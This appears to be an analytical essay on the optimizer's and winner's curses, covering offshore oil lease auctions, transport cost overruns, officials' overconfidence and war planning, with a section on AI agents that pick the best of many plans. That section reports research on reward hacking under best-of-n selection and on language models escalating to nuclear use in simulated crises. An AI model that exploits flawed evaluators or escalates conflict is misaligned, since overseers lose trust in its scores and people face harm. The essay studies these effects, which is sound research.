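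Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, studied 1,200 tracts of the outer continental shelf (OCS) off Louisiana and Texas that the US government sold between 1954 and 1969. The companies submitted sealed bids, and the winner paid its bid plus a sixth of the revenue from any oil or gas. The economists estimated each tract's profit from production and drilling records, using oil and gas prices at the date of the sale. They then worked out what each company would have earned if it had won every tract it bid on, at the price it had offered.

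The companies made an average profit of $1.63 million, in 1972 dollars, on the tracts they won. If each of the 4,050 bids had won, the average would have been $3.76 million. The losing bids would therefore have earned an average of about $4.7 million.

| Bidder | Bids | Tracts won | Average profit per tract won | Average profit per tract if it had won them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 426 | 164 | $3.25m | $5.09m |
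| Standard Oil of California | 398 | 125 | $1.57m | $5.76m |
| Standard Oil of New Jersey | 293 | 94 | $3.63m | $2.78m |
| Union | 117 | 30 | $6.21m | $6.32m |
| Forest | 142 | 57 | −$0.17m | $3.81m |
| Phillips | 128 | 33 | −$2.76m | $2.56m |
| Texaco | 128 | 44 | −$8.50m | −$1.18m |
| All bidders | 4,050 | 1,200 | $1.63m | $3.76m |

Hendricks and colleagues sorted the bidders into eighteen companies and groups, and sixteen of them did worse on the tracts they won than they would have done had they won every tract they bid for. Selection would produce this result, but it may not explain the whole gap. Promising tracts attracted more bidders, so a company lost more often on good tracts than on poor ones. This would have happened even if nobody's estimates contained errors.

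Texaco, by contrast, would have lost money even if it had won every tract it bid on, although those tracts were on average profitable before the price of the lease. Selection cannot cause a loss across all of a company's bids, won and lost, so the economists concluded that Texaco consistently overestimated what tracts were worth. Selection then made things worse, because Texaco lost much more on the tracts it actually won. The comparison would not reveal a small bias, however. Companies bid less than they think a tract is worth, so one that overvalued every tract by a tenth could still have shown a profit across its bids.

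The economists also calculated what each company would have earned if it had raised or lowered all its bids by the same percentage while its rivals' bids stayed the same. Twelve of the eighteen would have done better by bidding less. Shell would have gained little from its best adjustment, a cut of 15 per cent. Standard Oil of California could have raised its total profit from $196 million to $358 million by cutting its bids by 70 per cent, and Phillips would have done best not to bid at all. These are the best bids in hindsight, and for a few companies the best adjustment depended on one or two tracts.

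On wildcat tracts, which lie in areas where nobody has yet found a deposit, the average profit tended to fall as the number of bidders rose. Tracts with seven or more bidders were valuable, but the winning companies lost money on them on average. Companies that ignored the winner's curse would get such results, but Hendricks and colleagues thought it at least as likely that the companies had allowed for the curse without knowing how many rivals they faced.

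Suppose errors in the companies' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s, and every company bids 1.2 × s below its estimate because it expects a few rivals. With two bidders, the highest estimate is on average 0.56 × s too high, so the winner makes an average of 0.64 × s. With four bidders it makes 0.17 × s, and with seven it loses 0.15 × s. The companies could therefore make a profit overall and still lose money on the tracts with many bidders.

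Inexperience does not seem to explain the losses, because crowded tracts did even worse relative to the others in the later sales. The economists suggest that companies may have bid cautiously at first, seen high returns, and responded by bidding too much in the late 1960s.

When a tract lay next to a known deposit, a company that already owned a neighbouring tract had drilling results that its rivals lacked. Tracts were much less profitable when no such company bid on them, so its absence was a bad sign for the other bidders. The less informed companies suffered from the winner's curse when they won a tract that drew only one or two bids. But their average profit across all the tracts of this kind that they won was about zero, so they had lowered their bids roughly enough to break even. The informed winners kept 42 per cent of their tracts' total value as profit, compared with 23 per cent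 for winners on wildcat tracts.

### Overruns on roads and railways

Public works usually cost more than their planners forecast. A review of 21 studies found average cost overruns of between 0 and 50 per cent, and forecasts of use and benefit tend to be too high. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has argued with colleagues in a widely cited series of papers that promoters deliberately mislead the public. He reasons that honest errors would fall more evenly on both sides of zero.

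Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, reply that honest errors would look lopsided too, because we only see the projects that someone chose to build. In their model the forecasts are unbiased, and a project goes ahead if its forecast and unrelated influences such as politics together exceed some threshold. The forecasts for the projects that go ahead are then too optimistic on average, even if the forecast is only one influence on the decision.

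To see how large the effect could be, they took 461 road and rail investments that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010 to 2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the truth, added random errors, and chose the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 per cent, the chosen projects cost about 15 per cent more than forecast, and their forecast benefits were too high by a similar amount. At 50 per cent, both figures rose to around 30 per cent. Tougher competition also widened the gap between forecast and outcome. When they chose one project in ten from a larger pool, with errors of 40 per cent, costs were almost 40 per cent above forecast.

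Nobody knows how noisy the forecasts are, because the true cost of projects that were never built can't be observed. Selection could easily produce a 15 per cent overrun by itself. A 50 per cent overrun would require very noisy forecasts or very fierce competition, so some other cause seems likely. It is also uncertain how much the forecasts influence decisions. Some studies in Sweden and Norway found that the ratio of benefits to costs affected which projects went ahead, and others found little or no effect. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that forecast costs nearly always matter because money is short, and that officials discard many ideas on rough estimates before anyone publishes a forecast.

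They think there is substantial evidence of deception by promoters, but argue that overruns alone do not prove it. Deception and selection can also combine. If some promoters exaggerate more than others, a ministry that picks the most attractive forecasts will tend to pick the worst exaggerators, and the differences in exaggeration will act like extra noise. The same could happen in a war ministry where the army, navy and air force each promote their own plan.

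### Telling selection from bias

When people choose the option with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, and the error grows with the number of options. The estimates for the rejected options tend to be slightly too low. Bias instead raises every estimate by the same amount.

The table applies this to the planner whose plans of attack are worth 0.35 on average and whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.10. It shows the average error in the estimate for the highest-scoring plan and for the others, first with random errors alone and then when the staff also overrates every plan by 0.05.

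| Number of plans | Chosen plan, random errors only | Rejected plans, random errors only | Chosen plan, with bias | Rejected plans, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| 5 | +0.10 | −0.03 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| 20 | +0.17 | −0.01 | +0.22 | +0.04 |

A historian who checked only the rejected plans could be misled if there were few of them. With two plans and a biased staff, the rejected plan's estimate is right on average, because selection happens to cancel the bias. Averaging the errors over all the plans is safer, and gives zero if the staff is unbiased and 0.05 if it is biased. The Texaco comparison was of this kind, because it covered every tract the company bid on.

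Rejected war plans and unbuilt railways have no outcomes to compare with their estimates, although later experts can sometimes judge them. Eliasson and Fosgerau therefore derive a test that needs only the projects that went ahead. An excellent project can go ahead even if its forecast is too low, while a mediocre one needs a forecast that is too high. Suppose projects go ahead when their forecast value is above 100, and forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 20. Projects truly worth 80 that go ahead are then overrated by about 31 on average, and those truly worth 120 by only about 6. If the forecasts instead had no random errors and each promoter added 20 to the true value, every project that went ahead would be overrated by 20, whatever it was worth.

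If selection causes the optimism, the projects that turn out worst should also be the most overrated. But mistakes in measuring the results can produce the same pattern. If auditors record too high a final cost, the project will look worse and more overrated than it was. This seems a serious problem for wars, because the value of their outcomes is a matter of opinion.

### Officials' judgements when nobody is choosing

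Friedman's survey, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, shows the errors in officials' estimates before any choice among options. His participants were mostly colonels and officials of similar rank at four military colleges in Canada, the United States and Europe. Each estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The colleges gave the survey as part of their courses, and in most groups more than 90 per cent took part.

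The officials were too sure about unlikely statements as well as likely ones. Statements they rated 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen groups that took the survey were overconfident. The pattern also appeared when officials used words instead of numbers, and it was stronger for forecasts than for facts.

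Friedman scored each official by the squared gap between the probabilities given and the truth, so lower scores are better. Someone who answered 50 per cent to everything would score 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 per cent scored worse than 0.250. The statements they rated as likelier were true more often, so the officials did know something, but their excessive certainty cancelled out the benefit.

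These errors run in both directions, but they can still favour attacking. Suppose war costs 0.2 and a settlement is worth 0.5, so that attacking is better than settling only if the chance of winning is above 70 per cent. If judgements about war were as inaccurate as those in the survey, a plan rated at 90 per cent would win 58 per cent of the time, so it would look worth 0.7 but be worth 0.38. A plan rated at 10 per cent would win 32 per cent of the time, but attacking would still be the wrong choice, so that error does no harm. A government facing a settlement worth only 0.1 could make the opposite mistake and turn down the plan it rated at 10 per cent, although the plan was worth 0.12.

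To measure the officials' tendency to believe whatever statement they were given, Friedman asked some of them for the chances that the armed group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others for the chances of the reverse. The two groups' average answers should add up to 100 per cent. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the sum averaged 110 per cent, and it exceeded 100 in 244 pairs. Officials therefore overrated a typical statement by about 5 percentage points. A staff that overrated every plan's chance of victory by as much would have the 0.05 bias shown in the table.

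Friedman thinks this tendency may have contributed to an error about Iraq. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Saddam Hussein was importing aluminium tubes to make centrifuges for enriching uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. He suggests that the analysts may have been readier to believe this because the intelligence process was built around one question, whether Iraq was making nuclear weapons. An error like this encourages war by making peace look more dangerous, even if nobody overestimates how well an attack would go.

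The survey measured quick intuitions, but officials put more effort into real decisions. Evidence from written analyses is more mixed. Friedman cites a study of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in American intelligence estimates. The judgements were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. A study of 99 forecasts by American analysts found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. Intuition may still matter a great deal, because first impressions tend to influence later analysis and some decisions leave no time for analysis.

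Officials who had Friedman's two minutes of training scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for those without it, and nearly all the improvement came from claiming less certainty. The trained officials still did worse on average than someone who answered 50 per cent to every question. Each official took the survey only once, so it does not show how long the effect lasts.

All nineteen groups of officials were overconfident, while among the oil companies only Texaco clearly overvalued the tracts it bid on. The difference may be partly due to feedback. An oil company learns within a few years what its tract contained, but most officials, Friedman notes, never receive explicit feedback on their judgements of probability.

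### Two accounts of optimism before wars

Kahneman and Renshon, and Johnson and Tierney, attribute optimism about war to biases in how people think. Selection would produce optimism even in unbiased people. Both accounts can be true, but they fit different kinds of evidence.

The kind of mistake a government made can help show whether its optimism came from selection or from bias. Selection favors errors specific to the chosen plan, such as a mistaken belief that the enemy has left one mountain pass undefended, because such errors help put a plan ahead of its rivals. A mistake that makes every plan look better, such as contempt for the enemy's soldiers, suggests bias, which can also affect a government that never compared plans.

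The American decision to invade Iraq in 2003 seems closer to bias. According to Friedman, senior members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks, and relied on an intuition that the army could easily stabilise the country after toppling Saddam Hussein. That assumption would have made any invasion plan look better, not just the one they chose.

Selection may still have played a part at an earlier stage. Eliasson and Fosgerau note that a project has usually survived a long and partly informal screening before the public hears of it, and the same is probably true of ideas that reach a cabinet. If advisers dropped proposals that sounded difficult and forwarded those that sounded easy, a leader could decide intuitively on an option that others had already selected, and the records of the final meetings would not show the earlier screening.

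Johnson and Tierney's account explains confidence that keeps rising after a decision, without any new information, better than selection does. Selection can explain a sudden change of mind after years of caution, since one estimate that is too optimistic by chance is enough to cause it.

### Choosing carefully and winning often

Some political scientists argue that democracies win most of the wars they start because elected leaders choose those wars carefully, and others dispute this. Even if careful governments do win most of their wars, that would not show that they have escaped the optimizer's curse, because they could still win less often than they expected.

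Suppose the true chances of victory in the wars a government might start follow a bell curve with an average of 50 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The errors in its estimates are unbiased and have the same standard deviation. The table compares three governments that differ only in how high an estimate they require before they attack.

| Attacks if its estimate is above | Average estimate when it attacks | Share of its wars that it wins | Shortfall in percentage points |
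|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 59% | 9 |
| 70% | 76% | 63% | 13 |
| 80% | 85% | 68% | 18 |

The strictest government in this example has the best record, but its wars also fall furthest short of its estimates. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that a stricter standard for choosing public projects likewise makes the chosen projects better on average and increases the average gap between forecast and result. The strictest government probably still suffers much less from the curse in total, because it starts only about 2 per cent of the wars it considers, compared with 24 per cent for the least strict.

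A poor record in war would not prove the curse either. A government with little to lose from fighting might start wars that it expected to win only 40 per cent of the time. To show that selection had misled a government, a historian would need the estimates it made before its wars as well as the results.

Counting victories also leaves out what they cost. An attack with an 80 per cent chance of success and an expected cost of 0.2 looks worth 0.6, more than a settlement worth 0.5. If the war costs 50 per cent more than planned, the largest average overrun in the transport studies, the attack is worth only 0.5. The government has then gained nothing by fighting, even though it would still win four times out of five.

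## Tests of AI systems that pick the best of many plans

Researchers can check an AI system's estimates far more thoroughly than a historian can check a government's. They can record the system's score for every plan it considered, simulate the rejected plans, and repeat the same choice thousands of times. Nobody seems to have done this for plans of attack, but several groups have measured what happens when a system picks the best-looking of many answers, and others have put language models into auctions and simulated crises.

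### From many candidates to one action

An AI agent often chooses a plan much as the planner with twenty plans does. A language model writes several candidate plans, an evaluator scores each one, and the agent acts on the plan with the highest score. The evaluator may be a simulator that plays the plan out, or another model trained to predict which answers people would rate highly. When the candidates are answers to a single request, researchers call this best-of-n sampling, where n is the number of answers.

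A program can write candidate plans quickly, so n can be very large. If all the plans are equally good and the errors in their scores follow a bell curve, the highest of twenty scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations too high. For 12,600 candidates, the number in one experiment described below, it is about 3.9 standard deviations too high. Going from twenty plans, as a general staff might write, to 12,600 would therefore only about double the inflation. The increase might be smaller, because plans from one model tend to resemble each other and so share errors.

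Errors arise when the agent scores its plans, and running the simulator more often reduces only some of them. A simulator that rolls dice for each battle makes random errors, which shrink as the agent averages more runs. A simulator that ignores fuel will overrate every plan with a long advance, however often the agent runs it. When the agent takes the highest score, it favours plans that either kind of error has made look better than they are. Programs that learn by trial and error also overrate their own actions, because they take the highest of several learned values.

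*Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly edit a program, a set of instructions or a workflow, test each version, and return the one with the best measured score. It treats that score as the true value plus an error, and identifies the problem with choosing the best score as Smith and Winkler's optimizer's curse. An agent that keeps editing whichever version scored best can end up with a worse version than one it had earlier.

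Counting the candidate plans would not always show whether selection had occurred. In the limit, picking the best of many answers is equivalent to a common way of training a model on the same scores, so a model trained this way may produce overrated plans even if it drafts only one.

### When more candidates make the choice worse

The clearest measurements come from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers call the mechanism the winner's curse, although there are no rival bidders. Their method builds on earlier work on over-optimisation, notably a 2023 paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They treated the scores of a large model trained on human preferences as the true scores, and used them to train much smaller scoring models. They then used the large model to evaluate answers picked using the small models' scores.

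A small language model wrote 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 requests. The researchers trained their scorers on between 10,000 and 80,000 pairs of answers, and in some runs they added noise to a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. In some runs, as the scorer chose from more answers, the true quality of the chosen answer rose and then fell, even though its score kept rising. In others, the scorer could be so poor that picking an answer at random would have been better.

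The optimizer's curse alone cannot produce this fall, because choosing from more answers still improves the pick when the scoring errors are random and equally noisy. A fall means that the highest scores go disproportionately to bad answers.

In a second experiment, Khalaf and colleagues created such a flaw on purpose. They took 60,000 answers to one request and set the score equal to the true quality, except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher score meant lower quality. To calculate the effect in a simplified version, suppose an answer's score is its rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Its true quality equals its score up to 0.95, then falls in a straight line to zero at a score of 1. The chance that the highest of n scores is below u is uⁿ, which gives these averages for the true quality of the highest-scoring answer.

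| Candidates | Average score of the pick | Average true quality of the pick | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

This scorer is right about 95 per cent of all answers, so it would do very well in a test on typical answers. Picking by its scores also works well with six candidates, but with 50 there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one comes from the top 5 per cent, where the scorer is wrong, and the agent will then choose such a candidate.

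Khalaf and colleagues also prove that widening the search in best-of-n and similar methods either keeps moving true quality in one direction or changes its direction only once. They call this theorem the inevitability of reward hacking, where "reward hacking" means higher scores with worse results. But the theorem allows quality to keep improving, so whether a wider search does harm depends on the evaluator's errors among the top-scoring plans.

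The large scoring model in these experiments may itself be wrong, but the same pattern appears on problems whose answers are either right or wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports best-of-n results on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. With standard scoring, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of answers to choose from grew, but it kept rising with a more pessimistic scoring method.

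These experiments don't measure expected disappointment exactly, because a scoring model's numbers are not forecasts of a payoff, but they suggest that an agent with a flawed simulator could choose worse attacks by searching longer. A staff that tried twenty plans might never come across one that won only because the simulator ignored fuel, while an agent that tried ten thousand would probably find several and rank them first.

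### Language models as bidders

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had five language models bid in auctions like those economists have run with people. They instructed the models to maximise expected profit. In the common-value auctions, the item was worth between 20 and 29, and each bidder saw an estimate that could be up to 20 too high or too low.

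In tests of one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the researchers varied the number of bidders. When the winner paid its own bid, it lost money on average however many bidders there were, and it lost more when there were more rivals. The table compares these losses with the average error in the highest estimate, assuming that these auctions used the same range of errors as the others.

| Bidders | Highest estimate too high by | Winner's average loss | Price below the highest estimate by | Winners who made a profit |
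|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.0 | 2.54 | 9.5 | 24% |
| 5 | 13.3 | 4.40 | 8.9 | 6% |
| 6 | 14.3 | 5.46 | 8.8 | 4% |
| 7 | 15.0 | 5.55 | 9.5 | 0% |

GPT-4o bid below its estimates. The price was about 9 below the highest estimate regardless of the number of bidders, and this gap was too small to avoid a loss. It looks like the partial correction that people make for the winner's curse, but it may be only the profit margin that bidders leave when they have to pay what they bid.

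The bidders could also have avoided most of the loss without thinking about what winning reveals. An item worth between 20 and 29 is worth 24.5 on average. On the same assumption about the settings, the winners among seven bidders paid about 30, more than the item could be worth. If the instructions gave the range, as those for the private-value auctions did, GPT-4o ignored a fact that would have helped it more than reasoning about what winning reveals.

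When the winner paid only the second-highest bid, four GPT-4o bidders made an average profit of 1.30 and seven made an average loss of 2.83. All five models made larger errors when the winner paid its own bid, as people do. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, did best. In private-value auctions its bids were within 1.4 per cent of the theoretical ideal on average, but in common-value auctions its error was 30 per cent when the winner paid its own bid and 15 per cent when it paid the second-highest. Each figure comes from only 30 bids, and the figures do not show whether GPT-5-mini bid too much or too little. It seems to have been much better at calculating a bid than at inferring what winning would reveal about the item's value.

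In a separate experiment, GPT-4o played fifteen rounds of private-value auctions and saw the results of earlier rounds, but its errors did not shrink. Newer models may do better than these five, the latest of which dates from August 2025.

There seems to be no published test of language models in the takeover game, where a buyer bids for a company whose value only the owner knows. The usual form of the game would be a poor test of reasoning, because the best offer is zero and a model that simply bid low would do well. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) describes a better design, from a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman. The company is worth between X and X + R to its owner and 50 per cent more to the buyer. If the owner accepts an offer b, the company is worth (X + b)/2 to the owner on average, so the best offer is 2 × X. A naive buyer assumes that this average doesn't depend on his offer.

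| Range of values to the owner | Best offer | Naive buyer's offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 to 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.56 |
| 1.00 to 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The same mistake makes the buyer offer too much in the first case and too little in the last, and it costs him the same amount in both. A model that always bid low would do badly in the last case, so researchers can use this design to distinguish caution from understanding. The distinction matters for language models because several that Shah and colleagues tested bid too little in second-price auctions with private values, where people usually bid too much.

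### Simulated crises

Crisis simulations come closer to decisions about war, but they were designed to answer other questions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides moved at once, and each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, and chose its own from a list of thirty, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Each move had a hidden number on a scale from −95 to 1,000.

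At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. This does not show that the models overrated attacking, because attacking often worked in this game. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly held back in games without a deadline and lost all four against other models. It escalated much further in games with a deadline and won six out of eight. A player who wants to win under these rules might be right to value escalation highly.

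The forecasts show how well the models judged their rivals. The table gives the average size of the errors, in points on the hidden scale, and the average signed error, which shows whether a model tended to guess too low or too high.

| Model | Average size of error | Average forecast | Forecasts at least 200 points too low | Games won against other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 6% | 8 of 12 |
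| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 11% | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 8% | 4 of 12 |

Only GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals' aggression on average. It was also restrained in the games without deadlines, since a player who expects the rival to hold back sees less need to escalate. Optimism about a rival can make peace look better as well as war, so errors in these forecasts do not directly measure errors about the payoff from attacking.

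Payne also reports an "optimism bias" of 135 points for GPT-5.2, 172 for Claude and 179 for Gemini. He calculated it only from forecasts that underestimated aggression, so any forecaster who ever made such an error would have a positive score. Gemini has the highest figure even though it usually overestimated aggression.

The rival backed down after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level moves, and after 18 per cent of moves that involved the actual use of nuclear weapons. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that nuclear signalling would show resolve without provoking an immediate response, but Claude escalated at once. Whether the models were disappointed in general depends on how often they expected a threat to work. Payne's 90 items of data per turn cover assessments, forecasts, choices and reasons, but do not seem to include an estimated payoff for each possible move. The game did not define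 an overall payoff either. It declared winners by territory and knockouts, and its code did not specify how much a nuclear war should count against a victory.

Of the thirty moves on the list, 21 raised the pressure on the rival, eight made concessions, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. A model that judged every move with random errors of the same size would have tended to escalate, because it had more escalatory moves to overrate. But this cannot be the main explanation for the models' choices, because random errors would sometimes have ranked a concession first, and in roughly 650 choices no model ever made one. Something systematic kept the models from conceding, perhaps their training or, as Payne also suggests, a tendency to treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

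In one of two 2024 studies that Payne cites, several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In the other, models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. This difference does not show the optimizer's curse either, since the experts may have been too cautious or the models may have cared less about casualties.

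### Tools for military planners

Researchers are building programs that draft candidate military plans, which armed forces call courses of action. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes one from the US Army Research Laboratory. A commander enters information about the mission as text and images, and a language model supplied with excerpts from military doctrine drafts courses of action for the commander to review and approve. Goecks and Waytowich tested the tool in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II, comparing it with a human expert and with programs that had learned by trial and error. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System for Military Operations* (2026) predicts that language models will become more important in war games and military decision-support systems.

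A commander's approval helps catch some errors, since an officer who knows how much fuel a tank uses would spot a plan that ignores fuel. But a commander who doesn't know how many plans the program discarded is in the same position as the leader whose staff briefs her only on its best plan. COA-GPT can also revise plans quickly during a mission, which adds to the number it has tried.

Testing a tool against an expert shows whether its plans do well in the game, but not how far a plan's predicted result exceeded its actual one, or whether that gap grew with the number of plans the tool drafted. Some armies may already have better checks that are not public, since they have reasons not to publish how the tools they use work.

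### The missing test

No published study seems to measure whether AI agents overrate attacking by a larger margin when they consider more plans. Such an experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could simulate a dispute over a territory worth 1, give an agent some plans of attack and some draft settlements, and let it score each one with a fast, error-prone evaluator. They would record all the scores and the agent's choice, then run every option, including the rejected ones, hundreds of times in a more detailed simulator to estimate its true payoff.

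Researchers would need to vary the number of attacks and the number of settlements separately. If the two kinds of option were equally good on average and equally hard to score, selection alone would make an agent choosing among twenty attacks and five settlements attack 80 per cent of the time. With five attacks and twenty settlements, it would attack 20 per cent of the time. An agent that attacked much more often than this would be favouring attack for some other reason. The average scoring error for each kind, over both chosen and rejected options, would show whether the evaluator was biased towards one of them.

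The test would need only a modest number of simulated crises. If the options are all equally good and their scores have a standard error of 0.10, the chosen option should fall short of its score by an average of 0.12 with five options and 0.19 with twenty. With a hundred simulated crises for each number of options, the uncertainty in each average would be about 0.005.

A second stage could use disputes in which attacking is worse than settling, as it was for the planner with twenty plans. It should also include some disputes in which attacking is better, because otherwise a model that never attacked would get a perfect score.

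The researchers could then let the agent write its own candidate plans and count how many were attacks and how many were settlements. An agent that drafts ten attacks for every settlement has biased the choice toward attacking before it scores any plan. They could also tell the agent either that a plan had ranked first out of twenty or that it was the only one considered, and ask what payoff to expect. An agent that allowed for the optimizer's curse would give a lower figure in the first case.

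The opponent should respond in a fixed way in some runs and adapt to the agent's plan in others, to separate the effect of its reply from the effect of selection. The true payoffs must also come from a different program than the one that scores the plans. If one simulator supplied both, repeated runs would expose its random errors, but a plan that won only because the simulator ignored fuel would still appear to be worth its score.

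## Bayesian shrinkage and other corrections

If a planner knows how good plans of attack usually are and how noisy her staff's scores are, she can work out how far to shrink each score towards the prior mean, the average payoff of plans of that kind. Smith and Winkler proposed this remedy in *The optimizer's curse*.

### The formula

Let m be the prior mean, t the spread of true payoffs around it, s the spread of the errors, and v a plan's score. Suppose the planner keeps only a fraction k of the gap between the score and the prior mean, so that her corrected estimate is m + k × (v − m). This can go wrong in two ways. She keeps a fraction k of the error, which adds k² × s² to her average squared mistake. She also throws away a fraction 1 − k of whatever really sets the plan apart from the average, which adds (1 − k)² × t². The total is smallest when k is t²/(t² + s²), which gives

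corrected estimate = m + t²/(t² + s²) × (v − m)

If true payoffs and errors both follow bell curves, this is also the average true payoff of all the plans that receive the score v. Statisticians call it the posterior mean because it is the average after using Bayes' rule to update the prior with the score.

For the planner with twenty plans, m is 0.35, t is 0.05 and s is 0.10, so k is 0.2. Her highest score averages 0.56, which is 0.21 above the prior mean. She keeps a fifth of that gap and values the plan at 0.39, so she accepts the settlement, which is worth 0.50.

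The formula also shows how little this staff's analysis helps. The raw scores miss the true payoffs by a standard deviation of 0.10. If the planner ignored her staff and assumed that every plan was worth 0.35, the standard deviation of her errors would be only 0.05. Using the corrected scores lowers it to 0.045, so the analysis reduces her error by about a tenth.

Shrinkage can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one plan scores 0.60 with an error spread of 0.15, and another scores 0.55 with an error spread of 0.03. With the same prior, k is 0.10 for the noisy score and 0.74 for the accurate one. The corrected values are 0.375 and 0.497, so the plan with the lower score is much better. It is still slightly worse than the settlement on average, but it has about a 45 per cent chance of being better, so it would be worth analysing further.

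*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that choosing the option with the highest posterior mean leads to zero expected disappointment and, on average, an option at least as good as the one with the highest raw estimate. Both results hold in general because a posterior mean is by definition the average true value given the scores the planner sees, so no other rule can pick better on average.

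Corrected scores may also be wrong, as a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected, but if the prior is right, their errors average zero even for the chosen plan. The errors in the raw scores average zero over all the plans but above zero for the chosen one.

### Why the number of plans drops out

The formula needs no term for the number of plans, even though the curse grows with that number. A posterior already takes the data into account, so it is the same whether someone chose the quantity to estimate in advance or because it looked best. The statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to this in 1994.

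Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, illustrated the point with a simulation of drug testing. The true effects had a spread of 1 and the errors a spread of 2, so k was 0.2, as it is for the planner. Senn simulated 1,000 sets of ten drugs, then picked a drug at random from half of the sets and the drug with the highest score from the other half. The top scorers had higher scores and higher true effects than the random drugs. But when he fitted a line relating true effects to scores, its slope was 0.20 for the top scorers and 0.19 for the random drugs, a difference due to chance. Drugs with the same score therefore had the same true effect on average, whether they were picked at random or for having the highest score in their set.

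In the same way, a plan that scores 0.56 is worth 0.39 on average whether it was the staff's only plan or the best of twenty. Having more plans only makes a score that high more likely. A leader whose staff briefs her on a single plan therefore doesn't need to know how many others they discarded, provided she knows m, t and s. If she has no idea how good such plans usually are, the number discarded is her main clue to how far luck has raised the score.

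The number of scores also matters if the staff scored the same plan several times and reported the best result. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, gives an example in which 200 measurements of one drug are split at random into ten groups of 20, and the researcher reports only the group with the highest average. Suppose the planner's staff runs its combat model ten times on one plan, with independent errors, and briefs her on the best run. That score is on average 0.15 too high. If she shrinks it as though it were a single score, the corrected value will still be about 0.03 too high on average.

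The correction can also go wrong when plans are selected on a criterion the analyst leaves out. A cabinet might approve only plans that score well on both military success and cost, while the analyst corrects only the estimate of military success. If cheaper plans also tend to be militarily better, passing the cost test is some evidence of military merit, and an analyst who ignores it will shrink the estimate too far.

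### When the prior is wrong

The guarantee of no disappointment holds only if the planner's prior matches the plans her staff produces. The table shows what happens in the twenty-plan example when it doesn't. In every row, the true prior mean is 0.35 and the true spread is 0.05, and only her beliefs change.

| Prior mean she assumes | Spread of true payoffs she assumes | Average value she puts on the top plan | How often she attacks |
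|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.39 | almost never |
| 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 7% |
| 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 62% |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 2% |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 85% |

Shrinkage with a moderately wrong prior still prevents most of the attacks she would make using raw scores. If she thinks that plans vary twice as much as they do, she overrates the top plan by 0.06, but she attacks 7 per cent of the time instead of 85 per cent. The error in the last row is dangerous because shrinkage then lowers her expectations without changing any of her decisions. A corrected estimate always lies between the score and the prior mean, so if she believes that a typical attack is as good as the settlement, every plan that scores above the settlement stays above it.

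A planner might try to avoid the problem by claiming to have no opinion about how good attacks usually are. This in effect assumes that many attacks are spectacularly good and many spectacularly bad. In the formula, t is then very large, so k is close to 1 and the scores hardly move. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* treats this as a puzzle, since the same proof seems to show that someone who takes the estimates almost at face value should expect no disappointment. That result holds only if true payoffs do vary that widely, in which case the best option usually stands out and the curse is small.

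In a comment on Senn's post, Dawid warned that choosing what to estimate after looking at the data can enormously increase how much the answer depends on the prior. This happens because the chosen option tends to score far from the prior mean, where k makes the most difference. Raising k from 0.2 to 0.8 hardly matters for a plan that scores 0.37, but it raises the corrected value of a plan that scores 0.56 from 0.39 to 0.52.

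Shrinking the scores towards their own average does not correct an error that all the plans share. Suppose the staff overrates every plan by 0.05 because it is too optimistic about a new missile. The average is then also 0.05 too high, so the whole error remains after shrinkage, and the planner values the top plan at 0.44 instead of 0.39. If she shrinks towards a prior mean of 0.35 from some other source, only a fifth of the error remains, and she values the plan at 0.40.

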